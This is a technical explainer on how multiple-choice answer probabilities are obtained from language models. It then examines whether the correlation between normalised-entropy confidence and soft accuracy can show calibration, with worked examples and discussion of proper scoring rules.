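# Measuring confidence calibration on multiple-choice benchmarks from answer probabilities: normalised entropy, soft accuracy and their correlation

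## How a model's answer to a multiple-choice question becomes probabilities

A multiple-choice benchmark tests language models on a fixed set of questions, each with a short list of options and one correct answer. The main result is usually the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. But the model also computes a probability for every option, and the probability of its chosen answer may be 97% on one question and 31% on the next. If users could trust these probabilities, they would know which answers to check.

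Some evaluators use a single figure to test whether a model's confidence deserves trust. For each question, they compute a confidence score, defined as one minus normalised entropy, which is high when the probability is concentrated on one option. They also compute soft accuracy, which is the probability on the correct option. They then correlate the two across all questions and treat a high correlation as a sign that the model is well calibrated, meaning roughly that it is right as often as its probabilities imply. Whether this correlation can show that a model's confidence deserves trust depends partly on how evaluators obtain the probabilities, which they can do in more than one way.

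### Tokens and log-likelihoods

A language model works on tokens, the pieces of text that make up its fixed vocabulary, such as short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into next-token probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results, so that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1. After "The capital of France is", a model might assign 0.9 to "Paris" and spread the remaining 0.1 over tens of thousands of other tokens.

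The probability of a longer string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If the first token has probability 0.10 and the second has probability 0.90 given the first, the string has probability 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09. Long products soon become too small for a computer to store accurately, so evaluators add the logarithms of the probabilities instead. In this example, ln 0.10 + ln 0.90 = −2.30 − 0.11 = −2.41, which is ln 0.09. This sum is the string's log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and it is closer to zero for more probable strings.

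Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe how lm-eval, the widely used evaluation software they maintain, measures the probability a model assigns to an answer. The software appends a candidate answer to the prompt, runs the model once over the combined text without generating any new text, and reads off the log-probability of each answer token given the text before it.

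This requires access to the probabilities, which many commercial interfaces withhold, as Biderman and colleagues point out. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a mathematics benchmark, therefore ranks options by log-likelihood only for open-weight models and uses the generated text for closed ones. Other interfaces return only the most probable tokens. *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026) used the top 20. If some option letters were missing from that list, the procedure divided the leftover probability among them, up to a cap. If no letter had a usable value, it assigned every option the same probability. That last rule is reasonable for a survey simulation but would be risky in a study of confidence, because it makes missing data look like complete indecision by the model.

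### Scoring the letter

Suppose the question is which gas makes up most of the Earth's atmosphere, with the options A oxygen, B nitrogen, C carbon dioxide and D argon. In letter scoring, the prompt contains the question, the four lettered options and the word "Answer:", and the evaluator looks at the next-token probabilities of the four letters. *PalmX 2025* (Alwajih, El Mekki and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a competition about Arabic and Islamic culture, describes the usual method. The evaluator computes the log-likelihood of each letter, applies a softmax over the four values and takes the letter with the highest probability as the model's answer, so the length of the answer texts does not enter the calculation.

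Suppose the letters A to D receive probabilities of 0.06, 0.42, 0.09 and 0.03. These add up to 0.60, and the other 0.40 lies on tokens that are not options, such as "The" or a line break. Dividing each value by 0.60 gives the option probabilities, 0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05, which sum to 1. The softmax over log-likelihoods performs the same division, since exponentiating a log-likelihood returns the probability.

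*Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (2025) warns that applying a softmax to the probabilities themselves flattens small values towards an even spread, because *e* raised to any number near zero is close to 1. In the atmosphere example, this mistake would turn nitrogen's 0.70 into 0.32.

In most vocabularies, the letter B with a space before it and B without one are different tokens, each with its own probability, so an evaluator has to choose which to read. *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared the two readings on 15 models and found differences in accuracy of up to 11%. On MMLU, a benchmark covering 57 subjects, the choice changed which model ranked first, and reading the letter together with its space cut the calibration error of Gemma 3 4B from 7.4 to 1.7 percentage points. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, avoids the choice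 by adding the probabilities of both variants before rescaling, and keeps the unscaled total to check whether the model was answering in the requested format.

### Scoring the text

In the older alternative, the evaluator gives the model the question without the options and measures the probability of each answer's text as a continuation. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) calls this the cloze-style format and calls letter scoring the symbol-based format. Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?*, add a hybrid in which the prompt lists the options without letters and the evaluator still scores the full text of each one.

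In text scoring, every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by another number below 1. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluations, notes that ranking by raw probability can therefore heavily favour short answers. The common remedy is to divide each log-likelihood by the number of tokens or characters in the answer. Dividing by tokens amounts to taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities.

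The table shows this calculation for the atmosphere question, using invented likelihoods. "Carbon dioxide" is two tokens, with probabilities 0.10 and 0.90, and the other options are one token each. The last three columns give the option probabilities after a softmax over the log-likelihoods, first raw and then divided by length.

| Option | Likelihood of the text | No length correction | Divided by tokens | Divided by characters |
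|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| Nitrogen | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Carbon dioxide | 0.09 | 0.26 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| Argon | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.15 |

The same model outputs can yield a fairly confident right answer, a fairly confident wrong one, or nearly equal probabilities for every option, depending on how they are converted to probabilities. The per-character column is flat because dividing by 6 or 14 moves every log-likelihood towards zero, leaving little difference between them when the softmax is applied.

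The scoring method can change a model's measured accuracy. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) scored an English model of about a billion parameters on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. The model got 71.6% with raw log-likelihoods, 66.6% when these were divided by the number of characters in the answer, 65.7% when they were divided by the number of tokens, and 61.2% with a correction that subtracts how probable each answer is without the question.

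The effect of length correction on confidence gets less attention, though it may matter more here. *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), for instance, computes calibration error from option probabilities based on token-normalised log-likelihoods. Qian and colleagues say in a footnote that only the uncorrected scores yield the model's true probabilities. A confidence score based on length-corrected scores therefore reflects both the model and the correction.

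Text scoring also prevents the model from seeing the other options. Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) tested Llama-3.1-70B on HEAD-QA v2, their benchmark of Spanish health-care exams. The model scored 54.15% in English when they compared the likelihoods of the answer texts, and 83.15% when it saw all the options and wrote the number of its choice. They attribute the gap partly to scoring each option on its own.

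Weaker models can do worse when scored by letter than by text, because letter scoring also requires them to match an answer to its label. Biderman and colleagues compared the two methods on ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions with four options. The older GPT-NeoX-20B scored 38.0% by text and 26.6% by letter, barely above guessing, while Mixtral-8x7B scored 56.7% by text and 81.3% by letter. For capable models, then, letter probabilities are the natural measure of confidence, although whether they match what a model goes on to write is a separate problem.

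### What rescaling removes

In the letter example, nitrogen had a raw probability of 0.42 and an option probability of 0.70. Suppose a second model gives the four letters raw probabilities of 0.0006, 0.0042, 0.0009 and 0.0003. Rescaling gives it the same option probabilities as the first model (0.10, 0.70, 0.15 and 0.05), even though the first model was probably about to write a letter and the second almost certainly was not.

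In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use "option mass" for the total probability on the options' first tokens, and show how small it can get. Their prompt quoted a reading-comprehension question and asked the model to pick one of five numbers for how many of 100 readers would answer it correctly. On one item, Qwen3-4B began by answering the quoted question instead, so the five numbers together held about 5 × 10⁻¹² of the probability. Rescaling these probabilities still produced a forecast. Over 240 passages and three Qwen3 models, forecasts made this way were higher for readers' right answers than for their wrong ones 49% of the time, no better than chance. This rose to 62% when the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply so that a number came next.

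Rescaled values can still be useful when the option mass is tiny. In a second test, Guo and colleagues compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" after a model's own answer to a trivia question. The two words held a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, yet the rescaled value ranked a right answer above a wrong one 86% of the time. Low option mass is therefore a reason to check the score against the outcome it is supposed to track.

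The choice between raw and rescaled probabilities can determine whether a model appears well calibrated. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, used both to compute expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, for five small models on five benchmarks with five prompts each. The two versions differed by 0.149 on average, or by 0.114 when the same rule identified the model's answer for both confidence and correctness. In the most extreme case of the first comparison, Mistral-7B on a sentiment task, the error was 0.891 with raw probabilities and 0.066 with rescaled ones. A raw probability can never exceed its rescaled version, so the large error must come from underconfidence. The model was mostly right but assigned little of its total probability to the answer letters.

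In text scoring, some of the missing probability may belong to the right answer in a different wording. For example, a model may put probability on "N₂" that would otherwise go to "nitrogen", a problem described in *Surface Form Competition* (2021). According to *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023), this cannot change the model's choice if the probability outside the options is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the table, the outside probability is 0.66 and the gap is 0.11, so the choice could change. Even when the condition is met, the model's confidence in its choice can still shift.

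Rescaling also makes the correct option's probability depend on the probabilities of the wrong options. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied families of models as training compute grew. On ARC-Challenge, the raw log-likelihood of the correct option had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of the questions. After rescaling, this was true for only about 40%, because the probabilities of the wrong options also fluctuated.

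### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

The last step in ordinary scoring discards the probabilities. Hard accuracy is the share of questions on which the most probable option is correct. A probability of 0.70 on nitrogen counts as one right answer, and so would 0.26 if the other three options were each slightly lower. Qian and colleagues observe that when a model's probability on the correct option rises steadily during training, its accuracy doesn't improve until that option overtakes the others.

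A confidence score is meant to restore some of this information, and it can be judged separately on calibration and discrimination. A score is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the answers are right, so about 70% of the answers to which a model gives 70% should be right. A score discriminates well if it separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever scale it uses.

If a model puts 0.60 on its chosen option for each of 100 questions and gets 60 right, it is perfectly calibrated on that set. However, its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check, because every answer has the same score. If another model puts 0.95 on each of its 60 right answers and 0.85 on each of its 40 wrong ones, its discrimination is perfect, since a cut-off at 0.90 separates the wrong answers from the right ones. Its calibration is very poor, because the answers it gives 0.85 are never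 right.

Lin gives a real example of scores that rank people well but are too high or too low overall, though these scores measure severity rather than probability. Two models rated depression from interview transcripts, and ranked people who screened positive on a questionnaire above those who did not almost equally well (0.81 and 0.80, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). But out of 100 people, 30 of whom screened positive, the first model would flag 24 and the second 80. Lin compares such a rater to a bathroom scale whose zero is in the wrong place. Resetting the zero changes how many people cross the threshold but not their order.

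### What a correlation measures

A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that describes how two quantities vary together, here across the questions of a benchmark. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points, one per question, follow a straight line. It equals 1 when they lie exactly on a rising line of any steepness, and it doesn't change if you add a constant to either quantity or multiply it by a positive number. The Spearman correlation is the Pearson correlation of the values' ranks, so it equals 1 whenever the questions have the same order on both quantities.

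If four questions have confidence scores of 0.90, 0.92, 0.94 and 0.96, and the probabilities on the correct option are 0.30, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60 respectively, the Pearson and Spearman correlations are both exactly 1, even though confidence exceeds the probability on the correct option by at least 0.36 on every question. If the last probability is 0.99 instead, Spearman stays at 1 because the order is the same, but Pearson drops to about 0.92 because the points no longer lie on a line.

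Data on human language also show that correlation does not depend on the overall level of the probabilities. *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026) compared the probabilities that Pythia models assign to words with the share of people who supply those words when completing a sentence. The Pearson correlation was 0.492 and the Spearman correlation 0.485. Words that three-quarters of people supplied received a probability of only about 0.25 from the models. Multiplying every model probability by three would raise those words to the human level without changing either correlation.

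## Confidence from entropy, and soft accuracy against hard accuracy

The option probabilities for one question are a list of numbers, but a correlation needs a single confidence score per question. One way to get it is from entropy, a measure of how widely a probability distribution spreads. For a question with c options and option probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the formulas are:

- normalised entropy = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + … ) / ln c
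- entropy confidence = 1 − normalised entropy
- mean confidence = the average entropy confidence over all questions
- soft accuracy = the probability on the correct option, for one question or averaged over all questions

Heydari Rad, Afari and Momtazi (2025), in *FarsiMCQGen*, use these formulas to test models on Persian general-knowledge questions.

An option with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy. The sum in the first formula is 0 when one option has all the probability, and it reaches its maximum, ln c, when every option has the same probability. Dividing by ln c therefore gives a scale from 0 to 1.

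Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 to four options. The first contributes −0.70 × ln 0.70 = 0.25 to the entropy and the others contribute 0.23 each, for a total of 0.94. Dividing by ln 4, which is 1.39, gives a normalised entropy of 0.68, so entropy confidence is 1 − 0.68 = 0.32. Soft accuracy is 0.70 if the first option is correct and 0.10 if any other option is. Entropy confidence is 0.32 in both cases because its formula doesn't use the correct answer.

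### Entropy confidence is not a probability

Entropy confidence differs from the chance of being right. If this model is well calibrated, its chosen answer has a 70% chance of being right, even though its confidence is 0.32. A model that spreads its probability evenly over four options has an entropy confidence of 0, although a guess would still be right a quarter of the time.

The same problem affects averages. If a calibrated model gives the four options probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 on every question of a benchmark, its mean confidence is 0.32 and its hard accuracy is 0.70. That gap would make the model look badly underconfident, even though its probabilities are exactly right.

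No conversion formula can fix this, because entropy confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other options. The table compares entropy confidence with two simpler scores, the top probability and the margin (the largest option probability minus the second-largest).

| Option probabilities | Top probability | Margin | Entropy confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70, 0.30, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
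| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.32 |
| 0.50, 0.50, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.50, 0.17, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

When the top answer has a probability of 0.50, entropy confidence is 0.50 if one other option has all the remaining probability and 0.10 if three other options split it equally. A calibrated model would be right half the time in both cases.

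Entropy confidence can also rank questions in the wrong order. It is higher for an even split between two options (0.50) than for probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 (0.32), although a calibrated model is more likely to be right in the second case. Someone who used entropy confidence to decide which answers to check first would therefore start with the one that is more likely to be right.

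Entropy is useful for measuring how far the model has narrowed down the options. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy gives the number of equally likely options with the same entropy. This is 2 for the even split between two options, 2.6 for probabilities of 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, and 3.5 when one option has half the probability and three share the rest equally. A model that rules out two of the four options shows some knowledge, even if it gives the other two equal probability. But entropy describes the whole distribution, and a user deciding whether to trust an answer needs information about the option the model chose.

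### Top probability and margin

Of the three scores, only the top probability can be read directly as an estimate of how often the chosen answer is right. The margin measures how far the probability of the chosen answer exceeds that of the runner-up. For an even split between two options, the margin is 0, while entropy confidence is 0.50.

The margin can nevertheless look better calibrated than the top probability. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, tested both measures on factual statements, such as where a person died, with a fixed set of candidate answers. They sorted each model's answers by confidence into groups of equal size and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy. The average gap was smaller with the margin for every model in their main comparison. For Llama-3.1-8B, it was 0.040 with the margin and 0.086 with the top probability.

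The likely reason is that most of these models were overconfident, and the margin cannot exceed the top probability. Replacing a score that is too high with a lower one tends to reduce the error, whatever the lower score means. For a calibrated model that gives 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10, using the margin of 0.60 would create an error of 0.10 where there was none. Kissling and colleagues noticed that the margin can make a model look underconfident at the low end of the scale.

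They also tested a score called entropy confidence, which differs from the one defined above. They put each statement to the model in five wordings, computed the entropy over the different answers it chose, and subtracted this from 1 without dividing by a maximum. With natural logarithms, five different answers with equal weight would give 1 − ln 5 = −0.61, so this score can be negative. Its calibration error for Llama-3.1-8B was 0.433, far worse than that of the top probability. For the small, older OPT-125M, its error was 0.106, compared with 0.299 for the top probability. These results don't apply to the normalised score, which has a different range and is computed from a different distribution.

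### The effect of the number of options

Dividing by ln c puts every question on the same scale, but it does not make scores comparable between questions with different numbers of options. Suppose the top probability is 0.70 and the other options share the rest equally. Entropy confidence is then 0.12 with two options, 0.32 with four and 0.45 with ten. It rises because an even spread over more options is more uncertain, so reaching the same top probability is a larger reduction in uncertainty.

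If a model splits all its probability evenly between two options, its entropy confidence is 0 when the question has two options, 0.50 when it has four, and 0.70 when it has ten. The ten-option score is well above the 0.50 chance that a calibrated model has of being right. If a benchmark mixes true/false questions with ten-option questions, some of the variation in entropy confidence will come from the number of options, which can raise or lower a correlation calculated over all the questions.

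A comparison with human uncertainty shows that leaving out the division creates a different problem. Moore, Roberts and Watson (2025), in *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, gave ten small models 2,998 questions from opinion surveys. They computed "choice entropy", the entropy of the rescaled probabilities of the option letters, and compared it with the entropy of people's answers. The correlation was at least 0.5 for every model, while the correlation for top probability did not consistently reach 0.3.

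Two features of the comparison complicate what looks like strong evidence for entropy. The top probability was that of the most probable token in the whole vocabulary, so it also reflected how much probability lay outside the options. The definition of choice entropy also doesn't divide by ln c, although the number of options varied between questions. More options allow more entropy in both the model's probabilities and people's answers, which could produce some correlation by itself. Disagreement among people is also a kind of spread, so entropy is a natural match for it, but whether the model's chosen answer is correct is a separate matter.

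The number of options can also affect a model's probabilities themselves. Kissling and colleagues took facts with 60 candidate answers and varied how many of them the model had to choose between. Both average top probability and accuracy fell as they added candidates. In the smaller generative models, confidence fell faster than accuracy, so calibration improved. In larger ones, the calibration error stopped improving after about 15 to 20 options. Models with similar accuracy also had similar calibration errors across two datasets when the number of options was nearly the same. GPT-2 Large had an accuracy of 49.0% and an error of 0.330 on a five-option dataset, and OPT-6.7B had 49.3% and 0.323 on a four-option one. A calibration figure from a four-option test may therefore not apply to the same model when it has more options.

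### Soft accuracy as expected accuracy

Hard accuracy is the fraction of questions on which the model's most probable option is correct. Soft accuracy is the expected accuracy if the model instead sampled its answer from the option probabilities. If the correct option has probability 0.70, the model would be expected to get it right in 70% of samples, so the question contributes 0.70 to the total.

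Several papers use this measure under different names. *Do Large Language Models have Shared Weaknesses in Medical Question Answering?* (2023) calls it "expected accuracy" and reports it only for open models, because it requires the answer probabilities. *Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) calls it "soft accuracy" and computes it for yes/no questions about logic from the rescaled probabilities of "Yes" and "No".

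"Soft accuracy" has other meanings too. *On the Information Content of Predictions in Word Analogy Tests* (2022) computes it from the position of the right answer in a ranked list, without using the answer's probability. In datasets where several people have labelled each item, it can mean partial credit for an answer that only some of them gave. Comparing soft accuracies from two papers is only meaningful if both used the same definition.

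For a calibrated model, soft accuracy is usually lower than hard accuracy. If a model gives the four options 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 on every question, and the top option is correct 70% of the time, its hard accuracy is 0.70. Its soft accuracy is only 0.70 × 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.52, because the correct option has a probability of 0.10 on the other 30% of questions. The two measures are equal for a calibrated model only if, on every question, it puts all its probability on one option or divides it equally among the options with nonzero probability.

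When a model isn't calibrated, its soft accuracy can be higher or lower than its hard accuracy. *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* (2024) gives an example with two options. On 80% of the items the correct option is barely ahead, with a probability of about 0.50, and on the other 20% the wrong option has nearly all the probability. Hard accuracy is 0.80 and soft accuracy is about 0.40. If the two options swap probabilities on every item, hard accuracy drops to 0.20 and soft accuracy rises to about 0.60. So which of two models scores better can depend on which measure is used.

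### Estimating soft accuracy from repeated answers

An evaluator who can't see the probabilities can ask the model the same question several times and record the share of correct answers. With enough random samples, this share approaches the probability that the model will answer correctly.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated how much answer probabilities can improve the precision of a benchmark score. He treats the questions as a sample from a larger population, so random error comes from both the choice of questions and the randomness in the answers. Repeated sampling reduces the error from the answers, and using the probability of the correct token removes it. In his example, the chance of a correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Compared with one sampled answer per question, two answers reduce the variance of the score by a third, four by half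 and six by five-ninths. Using the probabilities reduces it by two-thirds, which is the limit for repeated sampling. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, that would lower the standard error from about 1.6 percentage points to 0.9.

The sampled and calculated versions can still differ systematically. If the sampled text isn't one of the options, an evaluator will normally mark it wrong, whereas soft accuracy uses probabilities rescaled over the options. In the earlier atmosphere example, soft accuracy is 0.70, but sampling the next token would give the correct letter only about 42% of the time.

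Measured soft accuracy also depends on how the evaluator draws the samples. *LUMOS* (Ye, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 11 answers per question and counted the share that were correct, which it distinguishes from the accuracy of a majority vote. Ten of the answers were random draws and the other was the model's most probable output, so the result is slightly closer to hard accuracy than it would be with random draws alone. For the calibrated model with a hard accuracy of 0.70 and a soft accuracy of 0.52, this procedure would give about 0.54 on average.

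Ye and colleagues also recorded how often each model gave its most frequent answer, a sampled counterpart of the top probability. Their results show that a model can be consistent without being right. On questions about events after its release, OLMo 2 7B gave its most frequent answer in 74% of samples on average, but only 34% of its answers were correct. That accuracy is lower than it would be on typical recent-news questions, because the researchers chose questions that the models failed without answer options.

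Sampling has an advantage when a model reasons at length before answering, because the probability it assigns to a letter straight after the question may not predict its eventual answer well. In such cases, Miller recommends drawing several complete answers and averaging their scores.

### Why soft accuracy rewards overconfidence

*Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a scoring rule as proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe. The rule is strictly proper if any other report has a lower expected score.

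Soft accuracy fails this test. Suppose that the true probabilities of the options being correct are p₁, p₂ and so on, and that a model reports q₁, q₂ and so on. Its expected soft accuracy is

p₁q₁ + p₂q₂ + …

This is a weighted average of the true probabilities, with the reported probabilities as weights. It is highest when all the weight is on the largest true probability, so the best report is 1 for the most likely option and 0 for the rest. *Linear Functions to the Extended Reals* (2021) uses this score, the reported probability of the outcome that occurred, as its example of a scoring rule that is not proper.

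The table shows how the scores change when the true probabilities are 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 but the model reports different ones. The scores in the last two columns are strictly proper. The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability on the correct option. The corrected linear score is twice that probability minus the sum of the squares of all the reported probabilities. Higher is better for all three scores.

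| Reported probabilities | Soft accuracy | Corrected linear score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.52 | −0.94 |
| 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.67 | 0.44 | −1.23 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | minus infinity |

Both proper scores are highest when the reported probabilities equal the true ones. Soft accuracy keeps rising, from 0.52 to 0.70, as the reported probabilities become more extreme, although the model has learned nothing new.

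An evaluator can produce this effect by lowering the temperature, a number that divides the model's raw scores before the softmax. A temperature of 0.5 squares the option probabilities and rescales them, which turns 0.70, 0.10, 0.10 and 0.10 into 0.94, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.02. Miller describes a true/false test in which the probability of the correct answer is uniformly distributed between 1/3 and 1. The expected score is 2/3 at the normal temperature and 3/4 at a temperature of zero, where the model always gives its most probable answer. He advises against changing the temperature just to make scores less noisy.

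A model that is already overconfident can also raise its soft accuracy by becoming more overconfident, even though this worsens its calibration. Suppose a model's top option is correct half the time and each of the other three is correct one-sixth of the time. Assigning these true probabilities gives a soft accuracy of 0.33. Assigning 0.70 to the top option and 0.10 to each of the others gives 0.40, and assigning 1 to the top option gives 0.50.

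Bröcker and Smith (2006), writing about weather forecasts in *Scoring Probabilistic Forecasts*, argue that the case for proper scores doesn't depend on a forecaster's incentives. An improper score can rank a false distribution above the one that generated the outcomes, which makes it an unreliable way to compare forecasts. This argument also applies to a language model, which doesn't choose its probabilities to please an evaluator. Bröcker and Smith call the continuous version of soft accuracy the "Naive Linear Score" and show that it favours forecasts with too much probability on likely outcomes and too little on unlikely ones. Their remedy is the corrected linear score in the table, which for answer options is equivalent to the Brier score.

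Hard accuracy is a proper score. *Properization* (Brehmer and Gneiting, 2018) shows how to turn an improper score into a proper one by replacing each forecast with the report that would earn the best expected score if the forecast were true. For a linear score with two outcomes, that report puts all the probability on the more likely outcome, and the result is the ordinary error rate. The same reasoning works with four options. But hard accuracy is not strictly proper, because it gives a correct answer the same credit at a probability of 0.51 as at 0.99, and so neither rewards nor penalises exaggerated confidence.

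### Why evaluators still use soft accuracy

Qian and colleagues observed that hard accuracy misses gradual progress, which soft accuracy does capture. If training raises the probability of the correct option from 0.15 to 0.35 on every question while a wrong option stays at 0.40, hard accuracy doesn't change but soft accuracy rises by 20 percentage points. For weak models, whose hard accuracy is close to guessing, a rise in soft accuracy may be the only visible sign of improvement.

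Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, tested whether smooth measures of this kind help in choosing training data. They trained models of 14 sizes on 25 collections of text and checked how often small models' scores correctly predicted which of two collections would produce the more accurate billion-parameter model. They scored the small models by hard accuracy and by several smooth alternatives, including soft accuracy, based here on the likelihoods of the answer texts. Predictions from smooth measures were more than 80% correct on MMLU, ARC and HellaSwag (a test of choosing sensible endings to short passages), with only 0.01% of the computation needed to train the large model.

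However, the improvement came mainly from measures other than soft accuracy. On five of the ten benchmarks, the small models gave better predictions when Magnusson and colleagues used either the likelihood of the correct answer before rescaling or the total likelihood of all the answers. Soft accuracy and the margin, which both fall when wrong answers become more likely, did not bring the same benefit. This may be because very small models first learn which texts are plausible and only later to tell right answers from wrong ones. Rescaling removes the first kind of progress. This explanation fits Schaeffer and colleagues' earlier finding that the correct answer's likelihood tracks training compute less closely after rescaling.

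Soft accuracy also has a statistical advantage over scoring a single sampled answer, because it removes the randomness of the draw. Hard accuracy computed from the option probabilities doesn't have that randomness either, but rounding every probability to right or wrong can make it less precise. In Miller's example of a true/false test where the probability of the correct answer varies evenly from 0 to 1, lowering the temperature from normal to zero does this rounding. The expected score stays the same, but the variance between questions triples.

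These are good reasons to use soft accuracy to track a model's progress during training or to compare models with similar confidence. But soft accuracy doesn't measure calibration, and a model with more extreme probabilities can have an advantage unrelated to knowledge.

### How far apart hard and soft accuracy can be

On four-option questions, mean confidence limits the difference between hard and soft accuracy, because 1 minus the top probability is never greater than the normalised entropy.

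We can show this by measuring entropy in bits, which means using logarithms to base 2. The maximum for four options is 2 bits, so normalised entropy is half the entropy in bits. The inequality therefore holds if the entropy is always at least 2(1 − m) bits. There are two cases.

If m is at least 0.5, merging the other three options into one with probability 1 − m cannot raise the entropy. The entropy of the resulting two-option distribution is 1 bit at m = 0.5 and 0 at m = 1, and between those points it lies above the straight line joining them, 2(1 − m). The entropy of the original four-option distribution is therefore at least 2(1 − m) bits.

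If m is less than 0.5, no option has a probability above m, so −log₂ p is at least −log₂ m for every option. Entropy is the average of −log₂ p weighted by the options' probabilities, so it is also at least −log₂ m. At m = 0.5, both −log₂ m and 2(1 − m) equal 1. As m falls, −log₂ m rises at a rate of at least 2.88 and 2(1 − m) at a rate of only 2, so −log₂ m, and therefore entropy, stays above 2(1 − m).

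*Rényi and Tsallis formulations of noise-disturbance trade-off relations* (2014) mentions known lower bounds of this general kind, which relate entropy to the error rate of the best guess. For four options, the two sides are equal only when one option has all the probability or two options have half each. The inequality also means that entropy confidence cannot exceed the top probability on a four-option question.

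The limit on the difference between the two accuracies comes from considering each question separately. If the top option is correct, hard accuracy is 1 and soft accuracy is m, so they differ by 1 − m. If another option is correct, hard accuracy is 0 and soft accuracy is at most 1 − m. In both cases the difference is at most 1 − m, and therefore at most the normalised entropy. Averaged over a benchmark, hard and soft accuracy differ by at most the mean normalised entropy, which is 1 minus mean confidence.

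The two-option example from *Bayesian Statistical Modeling with Predictors from LLMs* shows that the limit can be reached. If two options with zero probability are added to each item, normalised entropy is about 0.50 on 80% of the items and close to 0 on the rest, for an average of 0.40. This equals the difference between the hard accuracy of 0.80 and the soft accuracy of 0.40.

If mean confidence on a four-option benchmark is 0.95, hard and soft accuracy must be within 5 percentage points of each other, whether the model is usually right or usually wrong. Soft accuracy therefore adds little to hard accuracy for a very confident model. This limit can also be used to check published results. If a table reports a difference that exceeds the limit by more than rounding can explain, the figures can't all come from the same option probabilities. For example, an evaluator may have used length-corrected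 scores for one measure and uncorrected scores for another.

The limit on the difference depends on the number of options. It is half the mean normalised entropy with two options and 1.66 times that entropy with ten, so a ten-option benchmark can show a larger difference without any inconsistency.

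## The case for reading the correlation as calibration

Evaluators who treat the correlation as a sign of calibration usually consider a model trustworthy if its confidence is high when it is right and low when it is wrong, because users can then accept its confident answers and check the rest. Moore and colleagues use this idea to define a well-calibrated measure of uncertainty as one that is low when the model is very likely to be right, and high when its chance of being right is low or close to guessing. This definition concerns how uncertainty ranks answers rather than whether the model's probabilities match how often it is right.

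A correlation tests such a requirement directly. If x is a question's entropy confidence, y is its soft accuracy, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over the benchmark, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

A question raises the correlation's numerator when its confidence and soft accuracy are both above average or both below, and lowers it when one is above and the other below. In the table, models A and B assign the same probabilities to four questions and differ only in whether the most confident answer is right.

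| Option probabilities | Entropy confidence | Soft accuracy, model A | Soft accuracy, model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.94, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| 0.70, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 0.40, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The correlation is 0.96 for model A and −0.28 for model B. In a set this small, one confident mistake can reverse the sign, and those are the mistakes users most need to know about.

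### Why evaluators like a single coefficient

Calculating the correlation requires only the option probabilities from one pass over the benchmark. It uses each question individually, so the evaluator doesn't have to group answers by confidence and choose the number of groups, as expected calibration error requires. Because the correlation uses soft accuracy, it also gives partial credit when a wrong option is only slightly more probable than the correct one.

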